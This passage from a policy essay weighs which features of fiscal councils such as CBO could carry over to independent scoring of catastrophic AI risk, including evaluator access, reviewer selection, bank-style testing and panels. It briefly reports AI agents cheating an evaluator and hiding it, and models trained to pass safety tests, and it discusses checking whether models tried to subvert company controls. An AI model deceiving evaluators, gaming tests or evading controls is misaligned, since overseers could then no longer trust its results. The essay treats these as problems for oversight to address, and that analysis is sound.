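| The same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Access limited to what each assessment covers, and none to the company's internal Slack messages |
| Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, with temporary redactions to protect a few critical interests | OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
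| Several organizations with different expertise | Four organizations |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees.

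*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of the rule about conversations. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. By contrast, a CBO analyst who hears something useful from an official at the Department of Transportation can simply use it.

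Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't assess is still very useful, because readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

The other three assignments differ in how much freedom they allow. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He considers all four organizations good choices but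 says the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Anthropic has started giving a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. The company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all.

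These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may arrange third-party assessments "at the times and depths" most likely to be informative. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted assessors' access to details of their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. Few people would call a CBO score independent if Congress could decide which analysts saw the bill and for how long.

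### Claims too vague to check

More access would help less if developers haven't made claims definite enough to check. Cotra considers companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify, and says no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. For now, she would rather have outside investigators act like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for evidence.

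Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing evaluations around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI will examine four such claims. One is that models have not attempted to subvert the company's controls during internal use, a claim specific enough that a single clear counterexample would refute it.

Confirming the claim would be much harder. Suppose a company has 100 million transcripts of internal use, and evaluators read a random sample of 10,000 and find no attempts at subversion. They can be 95 percent confident that such attempts occur in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 transcripts, but there could still be almost 30,000 attempts that nobody has seen. Even if the claim is true, a scorer would still have to estimate the probability of catastrophe itself, using the sort of evidence Cotra wants investigators to gather.

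One of Cotra's reasons for publishing that evidence is that outsiders could then judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She concedes that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and must protect companies' intellectual property. Her team described its methods in the report on the Hugging Face attack, but didn't release its code or the prompts it gave its AI agents.

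Fiscal scorers face this kind of scrutiny regularly. Most budget data are public, so the White House's economists could publish a rival to CBO's estimate for the 2025 tax law, and CRFB could examine both. An economist who thinks CBO is wrong can redo the work without anyone's permission. Someone who doubts METR's assessment of a model would need an invitation from the developer or have to rely on whatever METR was able to publish.

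### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

The FRONTIER Act would largely settle who can compel the release of evidence, at least to reviewers. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent spending on AI development would have to open unredacted materials and records to a licensed reviewer at any time. Each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. This would give reviewers a much stronger claim to evidence than OpenAI's evaluators have.

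But according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each developer would "retain" its reviewer under the bill, which means it would choose from the licensed firms. The summary mentions no other payer, so the developer would presumably pay the reviewer too. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the reviewers' independence from the industry.

Letting developers choose their reviewers would bias the results even if every reviewer were honest. Suppose four reviewers would each estimate a model's risk, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. If the developer can guess which reviewer's estimate will be lowest and hires that reviewer, the estimate will be too low unless all four would have been too high, so the chance that it is too low is 15 in 16.

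There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects how truthfully they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit.

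An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund more easily than the repeated measurements. A second team can remeasure a chimney's smoke or retest a model's safeguards, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by measuring that probability again.

One argument for the bill, made in Fortune (2026), is that it would create a market for independent verification and so draw expertise out of the labs. That may well happen, and the expertise is scarce. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors. But under this bill the developers would be the customers, so the market would supply the kind of verification that developers want.

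The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely more on people with their own money at stake. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes making developers liable for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care, and requiring them to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to estimate the risk honestly. It can also refuse to cover a developer that won't open its records, which would keep that developer out of the market.

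No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so Weil would have courts charge developers for those risks in advance by adding punitive damages in cases over smaller accidents. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, which nobody could pay, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear that full expected cost, a court would have to add $10 billion of punitive damages after the smaller accident.

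This gives developers a reason to care about disasters that would bankrupt them, which ordinary liability doesn't. But the court needs the 1 in 10,000 figure to calculate the $10 billion. That is the kind of estimate a scorer would make, and events would be no more likely to test the court's version. Insurance might also settle who sees the evidence without making it public, because the insurer would learn what was in the developer's records and everyone else would learn the premium at most.

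### How bank supervisors test private models

Banks are a useful test of whether scoring can work when the evidence is private. A large bank builds its own model of how much it could lose on its trades, and it keeps the model, the trades and most of the data secret. Supervisors can inspect them, but the models are complicated, and a bank has a motive to understate its risks because it can then hold less capital.

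In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, adopted a check on banks' risk models. Each day a bank uses its model to estimate the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. Supervisors then count the days when the actual loss was larger. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three such days. Up to four puts the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the red zone generally had to hold a third more capital against its trading risks.

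Even an accurate model has about an 11 percent chance of five or more breaches in a year through bad luck. But if losses really exceed the limit on 1 day in 10, the bank should have about 25 breaches in a year and is more than 99.9 percent likely to land in the red zone. Supervisors can therefore catch a tenfold error within a year without understanding the model. A tenfold disagreement about the yearly risk of a catastrophe could take centuries to settle.

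Supervisors still need some power to compel the bank to report its actual losses truthfully. But they don't need to see the bank's secrets, because they can rely mostly on the outcomes.

The same banks also modeled their losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, known as operational risk. The rules set the required amount so high that a bank's losses would exceed it in only one year in 1,000, so supervisors would have had to wait about 2,500 years to expect two or three breaches. In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to replace these internal models with a standard formula. It said the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare, so the lack of a test wasn't the only problem. Still, supervisors kept the daily trading models, which they could check by counting breaches, and gave up on models of similarly private risks that they couldn't check that way.

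This suggests that openness and frequent outcomes can partly substitute for each other:

| | Outcomes come often | Outcomes come rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can examine most of the evidence | CBO's baseline projections | CBO's estimate for terrorism insurance |
| The firm keeps most of the evidence private | Banks' daily trading losses | Catastrophic risk from AI models |

People can judge an estimate by comparing it with outcomes if those arrive often, or by criticizing its assumptions if they can see how it was made, even if no outcome ever arrives. CBO's estimate for terrorism insurance was only partly open to the second kind of check because it relied on insurers' own models, but CBO published its reasoning and explained where the numbers came from. Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked in either way.

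Scorers could check parts of those estimates today with something like the banks' test. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop all but 1 in 100 harmful requests. A scorer who sends 250 representative requests should get through two or three times. If ten get through, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and the scorer can find this out even if the developer keeps secret how the safeguards work. Nobody can run a similar count to check the claim that releasing the model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar attack. The scorer has to see the developer's evidence to assess that claim, and legislators have to see enough of it to judge the scorer.

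## Which features of fiscal councils still work for AI risk

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024. Their features are worth copying only if councils change what governments do. Economists have studied this mainly by comparing governments with and without a council, and the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

### Whether fiscal councils change what governments do

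An early comparison, the IMF's *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* (2013), covered 58 countries from 1990 to 2011. It tested whether countries with a council had a better primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments), after allowing for each country's debt, the state of its economy and its fiscal rules (legal limits on deficits, debt or spending). Simply having a council made no clear difference. But the balance was better by about 0.9 percent of GDP in countries whose council had legal independence, and by about 1.4 percent of GDP in countries whose council costed policies.

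These features tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the figures which of them mattered. For example, the correlation between legal independence and heavy media coverage was 0.89. *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (Debrun and Kinda, 2014) presented the first cross-country dataset of councils' characteristics and also linked well-designed councils to stronger budgets.

*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compared each of 27 EU countries before and after it had a council. With a council, a government's errors in forecasting its primary balance were smaller by about 1.1 percent of GDP, or two-thirds of the average error. Governments also came about 1.1 percent of GDP closer to obeying their limits on spending and deficits. Both results are statistically weak, since chance alone would produce effects that large 5 to 10 percent of the time.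 The evidence that councils made budget forecasts less optimistic was even weaker.

When Beetsma and colleagues allowed for errors in the budget forecasts, the effect of fiscal councils on whether governments obeyed their fiscal rules was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that councils help governments keep their rules largely by making forecasts more realistic.

The main problem with this research is that disciplined governments may be the ones that create councils. Comparing each country before and after it created a council controls for lasting differences between thrifty and careless countries, but not for other changes that happened at the same time. Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain all set up councils between 2010 and 2014, just after a crisis had made their budget forecasts badly wrong, so their forecasts would probably have improved anyway. Councils that governments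 were forced to create would be a better test. EU law did force some governments to create them, but Beetsma and colleagues had too few cases to find a reliable effect.

*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) covers 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019 and uses differences in when councils were created to estimate their effect on forecasts. Growth forecasts improved within about two years of a council's creation, and budget forecasts after four or five. If governments had become more disciplined and created councils as a result, one would expect their forecasts to improve sooner. Metz and colleagues attribute the delay to the time a council needs to build a reputation.

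So councils probably make official forecasts more accurate, though it is less clear that they make budgets sounder. But every forecast in these studies was tested against the accounts a year or so later. The studies can't show whether a council would have the same effect without that test, so each feature has to be considered separately.

### A second estimate beside the official one

Every year CBO publishes its own estimate of what the president's budget proposal would do, according to its deputy director's testimony, *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (Hadley, 2018). A second estimate needs evidence and the same accounting rules as the first. Comparing the two shows whether the two groups of analysts disagree, and by how much, even without an observed outcome.

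Beetsma and colleagues found that councils had a clearer effect on budget forecasts than on growth forecasts. They think this may be because many organizations already publish growth forecasts, while the government has little competition in forecasting its own budget. If so, a similar council may be useful for AI, because a developer has almost no competition in estimating the risk from its own unreleased model. Outsiders have only recently begun to assess risk from inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first such assessment of a developer's internal systems, by METR, to March 2026.

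A second estimate would therefore still be useful for AI risk, but it would probably have less influence, because a developer can dismiss a scorer's estimate of 1 percent without expecting the outcome to show by a set date who was closer. A finance minister who dismisses the council's forecast knows that the accounts will soon show this.

An AI risk scorer would also have a different audience. The discussion paper *Fiscal Councils* presents a model in which a council with no direct power over policy still reduces deficits, because it helps voters tell good fiscal policy from bad and so gives politicians a reason to choose good policy. Voters don't elect the heads of AI companies, so the scorer would have to rely on legislators, customers, investors and insurers, some of whom profit when a company releases its model quickly.

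### Assumptions, scenarios and reasons for a change

Budget offices publish the assumptions behind their forecasts, and often show how the forecasts change under different ones. CBO, for instance, reports how its projections would change if Congress extended tax provisions that are due to expire. A reader who thinks an assumption is wrong can see roughly how much it matters without waiting ten years for the outcome. Publishing assumptions works just as well for AI risk, as long as the scorer can do it without helping criminals.

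Developers' risk reports still leave out important information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with a reporting standard called STREAM. No report specified what result would have proved its conclusions about a model's abilities wrong. None gave example test questions or fully explained how testers had tried to draw out those abilities. Security is a good reason to withhold some biology questions, but it is harder to see why it would keep a company from stating in advance which results would change its conclusions.

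Shared scenarios also still work. Treasury's yearly exercise for terrorism insurers shows that firms can all estimate the cost of the same imagined attack, and AI developers could all estimate how their models would affect a single imagined cyberattack. Their estimates would be comparable even if the attack never happened, but would omit any danger that the scenario's writers hadn't thought of.

Another useful practice is explaining why an estimate has changed. The OBR publishes tables that split the change since its last forecast into causes, such as new policies, a revised economic outlook and changes to its forecasting models. This could matter even more for AI risk, because a developer may replace its AI model between estimates, and readers need to know whether the risk itself changed or only the scorer's assessment of it.

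In the hacking example, the scorer expected 50 criminal groups, of which 40 percent would get past the safeguards and gain 0.05 percentage points each, for a total of 1 percentage point. Say that six months later there are 60 groups, better safeguards stop all but 10 percent of them, and a new version of the model gives each successful group 0.1 points. The new total is 0.6, and the scorer could explain it like this:

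| Reason for the change | Effect on the estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate six months ago | | 1.0 percentage points |
| More criminal groups | +0.2 | 1.2 |
| Better safeguards | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| A more helpful model | +0.3 | 0.6 |

A headline saying that risk had fallen by 40 percent would leave out that the model itself had become twice as useful to criminals. Readers who knew this and doubted the new safeguards would have reason to worry.

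The scorer would need to fix the order of the rows in advance, because the inputs multiply together and the effect of each depends on those before it. If the more helpful model came first and the safeguards last, the table would show a reduction of 1.8 points from the safeguards instead of 0.9. A developer that wanted to advertise its safeguards would prefer that order, although both orders end at 0.6.

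### A ban on recommendations

CBO never recommends a policy. The Joint Vienna Institute's *Independent Fiscal Councils* describes this as a core principle of parliamentary budget offices, which want to inform political debates without influencing the result. This restraint makes it easier for both parties to use the same numbers. An AI risk scorer can follow the same rule even without outcomes to check its estimates against, and may need it more because it has no track record.

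AI evaluators already face suspicion about their motives. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism. If a scorer estimated a model's risk at 1 percent and then campaigned against its release, the developer could easily dismiss the estimate as part of the campaign.

But analysts who are neutral about policy can still produce results that favor one side because of the rules they follow, as Sarin's complaint about the ten-year window shows. Similarly, an AI scorer that reported only risks would give an incomplete picture of a model that also helped doctors or defended computer networks.

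The ban would also need an exception for urgent dangers. If a scorer finds that a model is helping someone plan an attack, it should tell the developer and the authorities to act immediately. CBO can keep quiet about a tax cut it thinks is unwise, because Congress can repeal the cut later. Reporting an urgent danger is different from taking a position on how fast AI should develop, though people won't always accept the distinction in a heated debate.

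### One central number

CBO publishes specific amounts because budget rules require them. A budget resolution gives each congressional committee a dollar limit, and subtracting a range from that limit doesn't give a clear answer. Legislators also find a single number easier to remember and harder to misquote.

There is a reasonable argument for doing the same with AI risk. The earlier scorer, who gives equal weight to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent a year, has an average estimate of 0.37 percent. The scorer needs only that average to decide whether to accept a bet on the catastrophe this year, and should accept exactly the same bets as someone certain that the risk is 0.37 percent.

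But most people who use a risk estimate have other decisions to make, such as whether to delay a release and pay for more testing. If the risk is known to be 0.37 percent, more testing would waste money. If it might be 0.01 or 1 percent, testing could show whether the precautions are excessive or far too weak. If only the average were published, they couldn't tell whether more testing was worth paying for.

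Climate scientists have faced a similar choice. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet, likely by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. It declined to give a best estimate because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. By 2021 the evidence had improved, and the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 degrees.

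The best way to report catastrophic AI risk is as a range, with an explanation of what would move the estimate toward either end. A single central number fails as the main estimate, but the scorer can also publish the average for any law or insurance contract that needs one number.

### One official scorer, or several models and a panel

Washington has plenty of budget estimates, but Congress usually treats one as official, so a bill's sponsor can't shop for the one that shows the lowest cost. Relying on one office is also fairly safe, since the yearly accounts and rival economists can expose an office that is consistently wrong.

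An official scorer of AI risk would lack the first of these checks and have a weaker version of the second. If it left out a route to catastrophe, as the 2002 study of Fannie Mae left out a route to insolvency, it could repeat the mistake for years. In its open letter, AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators say how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. An official scorer with no rivals would have no other evaluator's conclusions to compare with its own.

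Some companies may be moving toward a single body. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body might get better access than any outsider. But if it became the only official source of risk estimates, the one organization able to contradict the industry would have close ties to it.

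The substitute with the best support is to have several teams model the same risk and an independent panel compare the results. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop mostly preferred several models, and the IPCC has worked this way since 1988. Outside research groups, rather than the IPCC itself, run dozens of climate models on the same emissions scenarios, and hundreds of volunteer scientists assess the published results. They use fixed terms for uncertainty, so "likely" always means a probability of at least 66 percent.

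An AI panel could ask five teams to estimate the risk from the hacking model, using the same disaster, period and baseline. They might answer 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 2 percentage points. The panel would publish all five estimates and find out why the highest was so far above the rest. Perhaps that team had considered that an employee might steal the model and remove its safeguards. The other teams would then have to include this route or explain why they thought it unlikely. Journalists would have all five estimates even if a developer quoted only the lowest.

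The IPCC has well-known weaknesses. A full round of its reports takes five to seven years, while an AI model may be in use for only months. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which lets them soften inconvenient sentences. Many climate models share computer code, so agreement among a dozen of them may be much weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent models. The panel can also miss errors, as it did when its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

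The same report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters this century, but left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists didn't yet know how to estimate them. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers ignored it. A panel on AI risk would have the same difficulty with any route to catastrophe that nobody could model.

An AI panel would also have less evidence to work with than the IPCC. The IPCC relies on published research, while AI companies keep much of the best evidence private. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperature records, and the IPCC's 2021 report gave less weight to models that had exaggerated recent warming. An AI panel would have no comparable record for testing models of catastrophe, so it could explain why estimates differed but often couldn't narrow the range.

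A panel can work faster than the IPCC. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established by the UN General Assembly, published its first thematic brief on September 21, 2026. In the brief, which covered July's attack on Hugging Face, the panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems. Two months is fast enough to be useful, although a brief about one incident is much easier to write than a comparison of risk models.

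### Credibility without a record of accuracy

A record of accuracy requires outcomes to check forecasts against, so an AI scorer can't build one for catastrophes. How much this matters depends on why people trust budget offices. Sarin thinks legislators trust scorekeepers because they present their numbers without spin, rather than because the numbers turn out to be right. That would help an AI scorer, which can be neutral from its first day. However, governments took four or five years to improve their budget forecasts. If Metz and colleagues are right that councils were building a reputation during that time, trust may depend on a record of accuracy. But councils could also have built their reputation by showing that they would criticize governments of either party.

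An AI scorer could build a track record on parts of its estimates, such as how often safeguards fail. For the rest, the best available substitute is regular outside review of its methods. The IMF's 2013 paper recommends that an advisory committee or a council's peers review its work every three to five years, and that a separate committee look for flaws in its design every five to ten years. The members should preferably be foreigners, who are less involved in local politics. The paper advises against yearly reviews because they could distract from the debate about the budget. An AI scorer would probably need yearly reviews anyway, because AI changes so quickly.

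Fiscal councils have started to accept external reviews. The OECD's standards for these bodies call for such reviews, and it conducted its first review of Canada's parliamentary budget office after the office's interim head requested one in September 2025. Reviewers can find a careless calculation or a missing argument, but they can't establish that a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening. They may also approve a bad estimate if they share the scorer's assumptions.

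### How a score can block a bill

Hadley describes CBO's estimates as advisory. The budget committees, not CBO, enforce budget rules, and they don't have to use its numbers. Yet the score can determine what happens to a bill, as in the invented example of the spill bill.

Each year Congress can pass a budget resolution that limits how much new spending each committee may approve. Say the spill bill's committee has $100 million left for the next ten years. CBO scores the bill at $190 million, so it exceeds the limit by $90 million. In the Senate, any senator can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill breaks a rule. The sponsor generally needs 60 of the 100 senators to waive the rule. In the House, the majority party can usually waive the rule when it sets the terms of debate.

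A separate law, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, keeps a running total of new laws' effects on the deficit and requires automatic spending cuts if they increase it overall. Congress has repeatedly canceled or postponed those cuts, which weakens the threat. Habit gives scores some of the influence that the rules no longer provide. Sarin reports that members of Congress often refuse to vote before seeing a score.

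The terrorism insurance bill showed that a score can have procedural force even when nobody can check it. A score for AI risk could therefore have the same force, but a bad estimate would have as much power as a good one.

For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be a law that blocked a release when the scorer's estimate exceeded a threshold, unless a regulator granted a waiver. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds that an estimate could exceed, and don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders can usually ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They suggest changing this in three steps: a company publishes who can stop a release, it signs a contract that gives an outsider that power, and a law then makes the arrangement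 binding.

Congress's budget rules bind only Congress, and a bill's sponsor can't sue CBO over a disappointing score. But a company whose product the government has blocked can go to court and demand that the regulator justify its risk estimate. The regulator would struggle to defend an estimate of 1 percent if another competent scorer had said 0.1 percent and no event was likely to show which was right.

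A duty to reply would be easier to defend. Many European fiscal councils have "comply or explain" arrangements, under which the government must either follow the council's assessment or say publicly why it disagrees. Beetsma and colleagues describe experience with these arrangements as mixed. A government can satisfy the rule with a few paragraphs that lack substance, and so could a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more demanding record of who made each decision and how many decisions changed after a challenge.

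Giving risk estimates procedural force would therefore work for AI if the consequences depended on the strength of the evidence. The law could require a company to respond in detail to a high estimate of catastrophic risk before release. It could let the regulator block a release only on the basis of claims the regulator can test repeatedly, such as how often safeguards stop harmful requests. A court reviewing the block then wouldn't need to take anyone's estimate of catastrophe on trust.

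### What AI companies do with evaluators' findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides some evidence of what happens without a duty to reply. It examined 449 evaluation reports on advanced AI from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. The reports covered March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 distinct findings.

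The researchers kept 211 findings that identified a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer, judged by the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a public document in which the developer described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of them, or 86 percent.

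The study found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one of the 40 led to binding action.

The 86 percent may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some companies may have good reasons not to disclose a weakness they have just fixed. The study also doesn't report how often governments act on fiscal councils' findings, and that rate might be low too.

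Even so, the result weakens the hope that publishing findings is enough to make companies visibly act on them. A duty to reply would have required 179 answers. In some, the company would have disclosed repairs that nobody outside it knew about, and in others it would have had to defend doing nothing. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies' behavior more consistent.

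### Bills and models made to score well

Once a score has consequences, people try to get a better one. Sarin cites research in which the people who draft bills said they routinely change the text to meet a budget target. One of them said that with tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score."

This is often the purpose of the score. If the sponsor of the spill bill cut the refund from 80 to 65 percent and 210 towns a year applied, the bill would cost about $91 million over ten years and fit within the committee's $100 million. The government would really spend less. But the sponsor could also keep the refund at 80 percent and delay it until the sixth year. The score would fall to $95 million because the ten-year window would contain only five years of higher refunds, but the program would cost just as much once it started.

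Rules can close some of these gaps. CBO assumes that many benefit programs will continue past their expiration dates, which makes it harder to disguise a permanent program as a temporary one. But Hadley points out that CBO then scores a bill to extend such a program as costing nothing.

A developer can also improve its results either by making its model safer or by just training it to pass the test. Suppose a scorer tries 500 harmful requests and the model helps with 4 percent of them. The developer obtains the requests and trains the model until it helps with only one, or 0.2 percent. If the training doesn't carry over well, the model may still help with 3 percent of the requests that real criminals make, so the danger would have fallen by a quarter even though the test result improved twentyfold.

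A model that has learned the test is harder to detect than a delayed refund. The refund's start date is in the text of the bill, where CBO's analysts and the sponsor's opponents can read it, but nobody can see this by reading a model's weights. Unlike a bill, a model may also add to the problem through its own behavior. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents in the OpenAI incident cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

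CBO's practice of giving sponsors preliminary estimates would have to change for AI, because developers with unlimited previews could keep adjusting a model until it passed. The scorer should keep its test questions secret, replace them often and retest some models after release. It could still tell a developer, for example, that a model's safeguards fail when users disguise their purpose, without revealing which disguises it tried.

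### Verdicts on each feature

| Feature of fiscal councils | What it mainly needs | Verdict for AI risk | Change or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published second estimate | Evidence and common rules | Keeps working, with less force | None |
| Stated assumptions and common scenarios | Common rules | Keeps working | None |
| Tables explaining changes | A fixed method of calculation | Keeps working | None |
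| Ban on policy recommendations | Restraint by the scorer | Works if altered | Allow warnings of urgent danger |
| Single central number | Agreement on what "central" means | Fails as the main result | A range with reasons, plus an average where a rule needs one |
| One official scorer | Outcomes or rivals that expose its errors | Fails | Several risk models compared by an independent panel |
| Credibility from past accuracy | Outcomes | Fails for catastrophes | Outside reviews of methods and a record on testable parts |
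| Procedural force | A law that gives the score consequences | Works if altered | A duty to reply, with blocking only for failures in repeatable tests |
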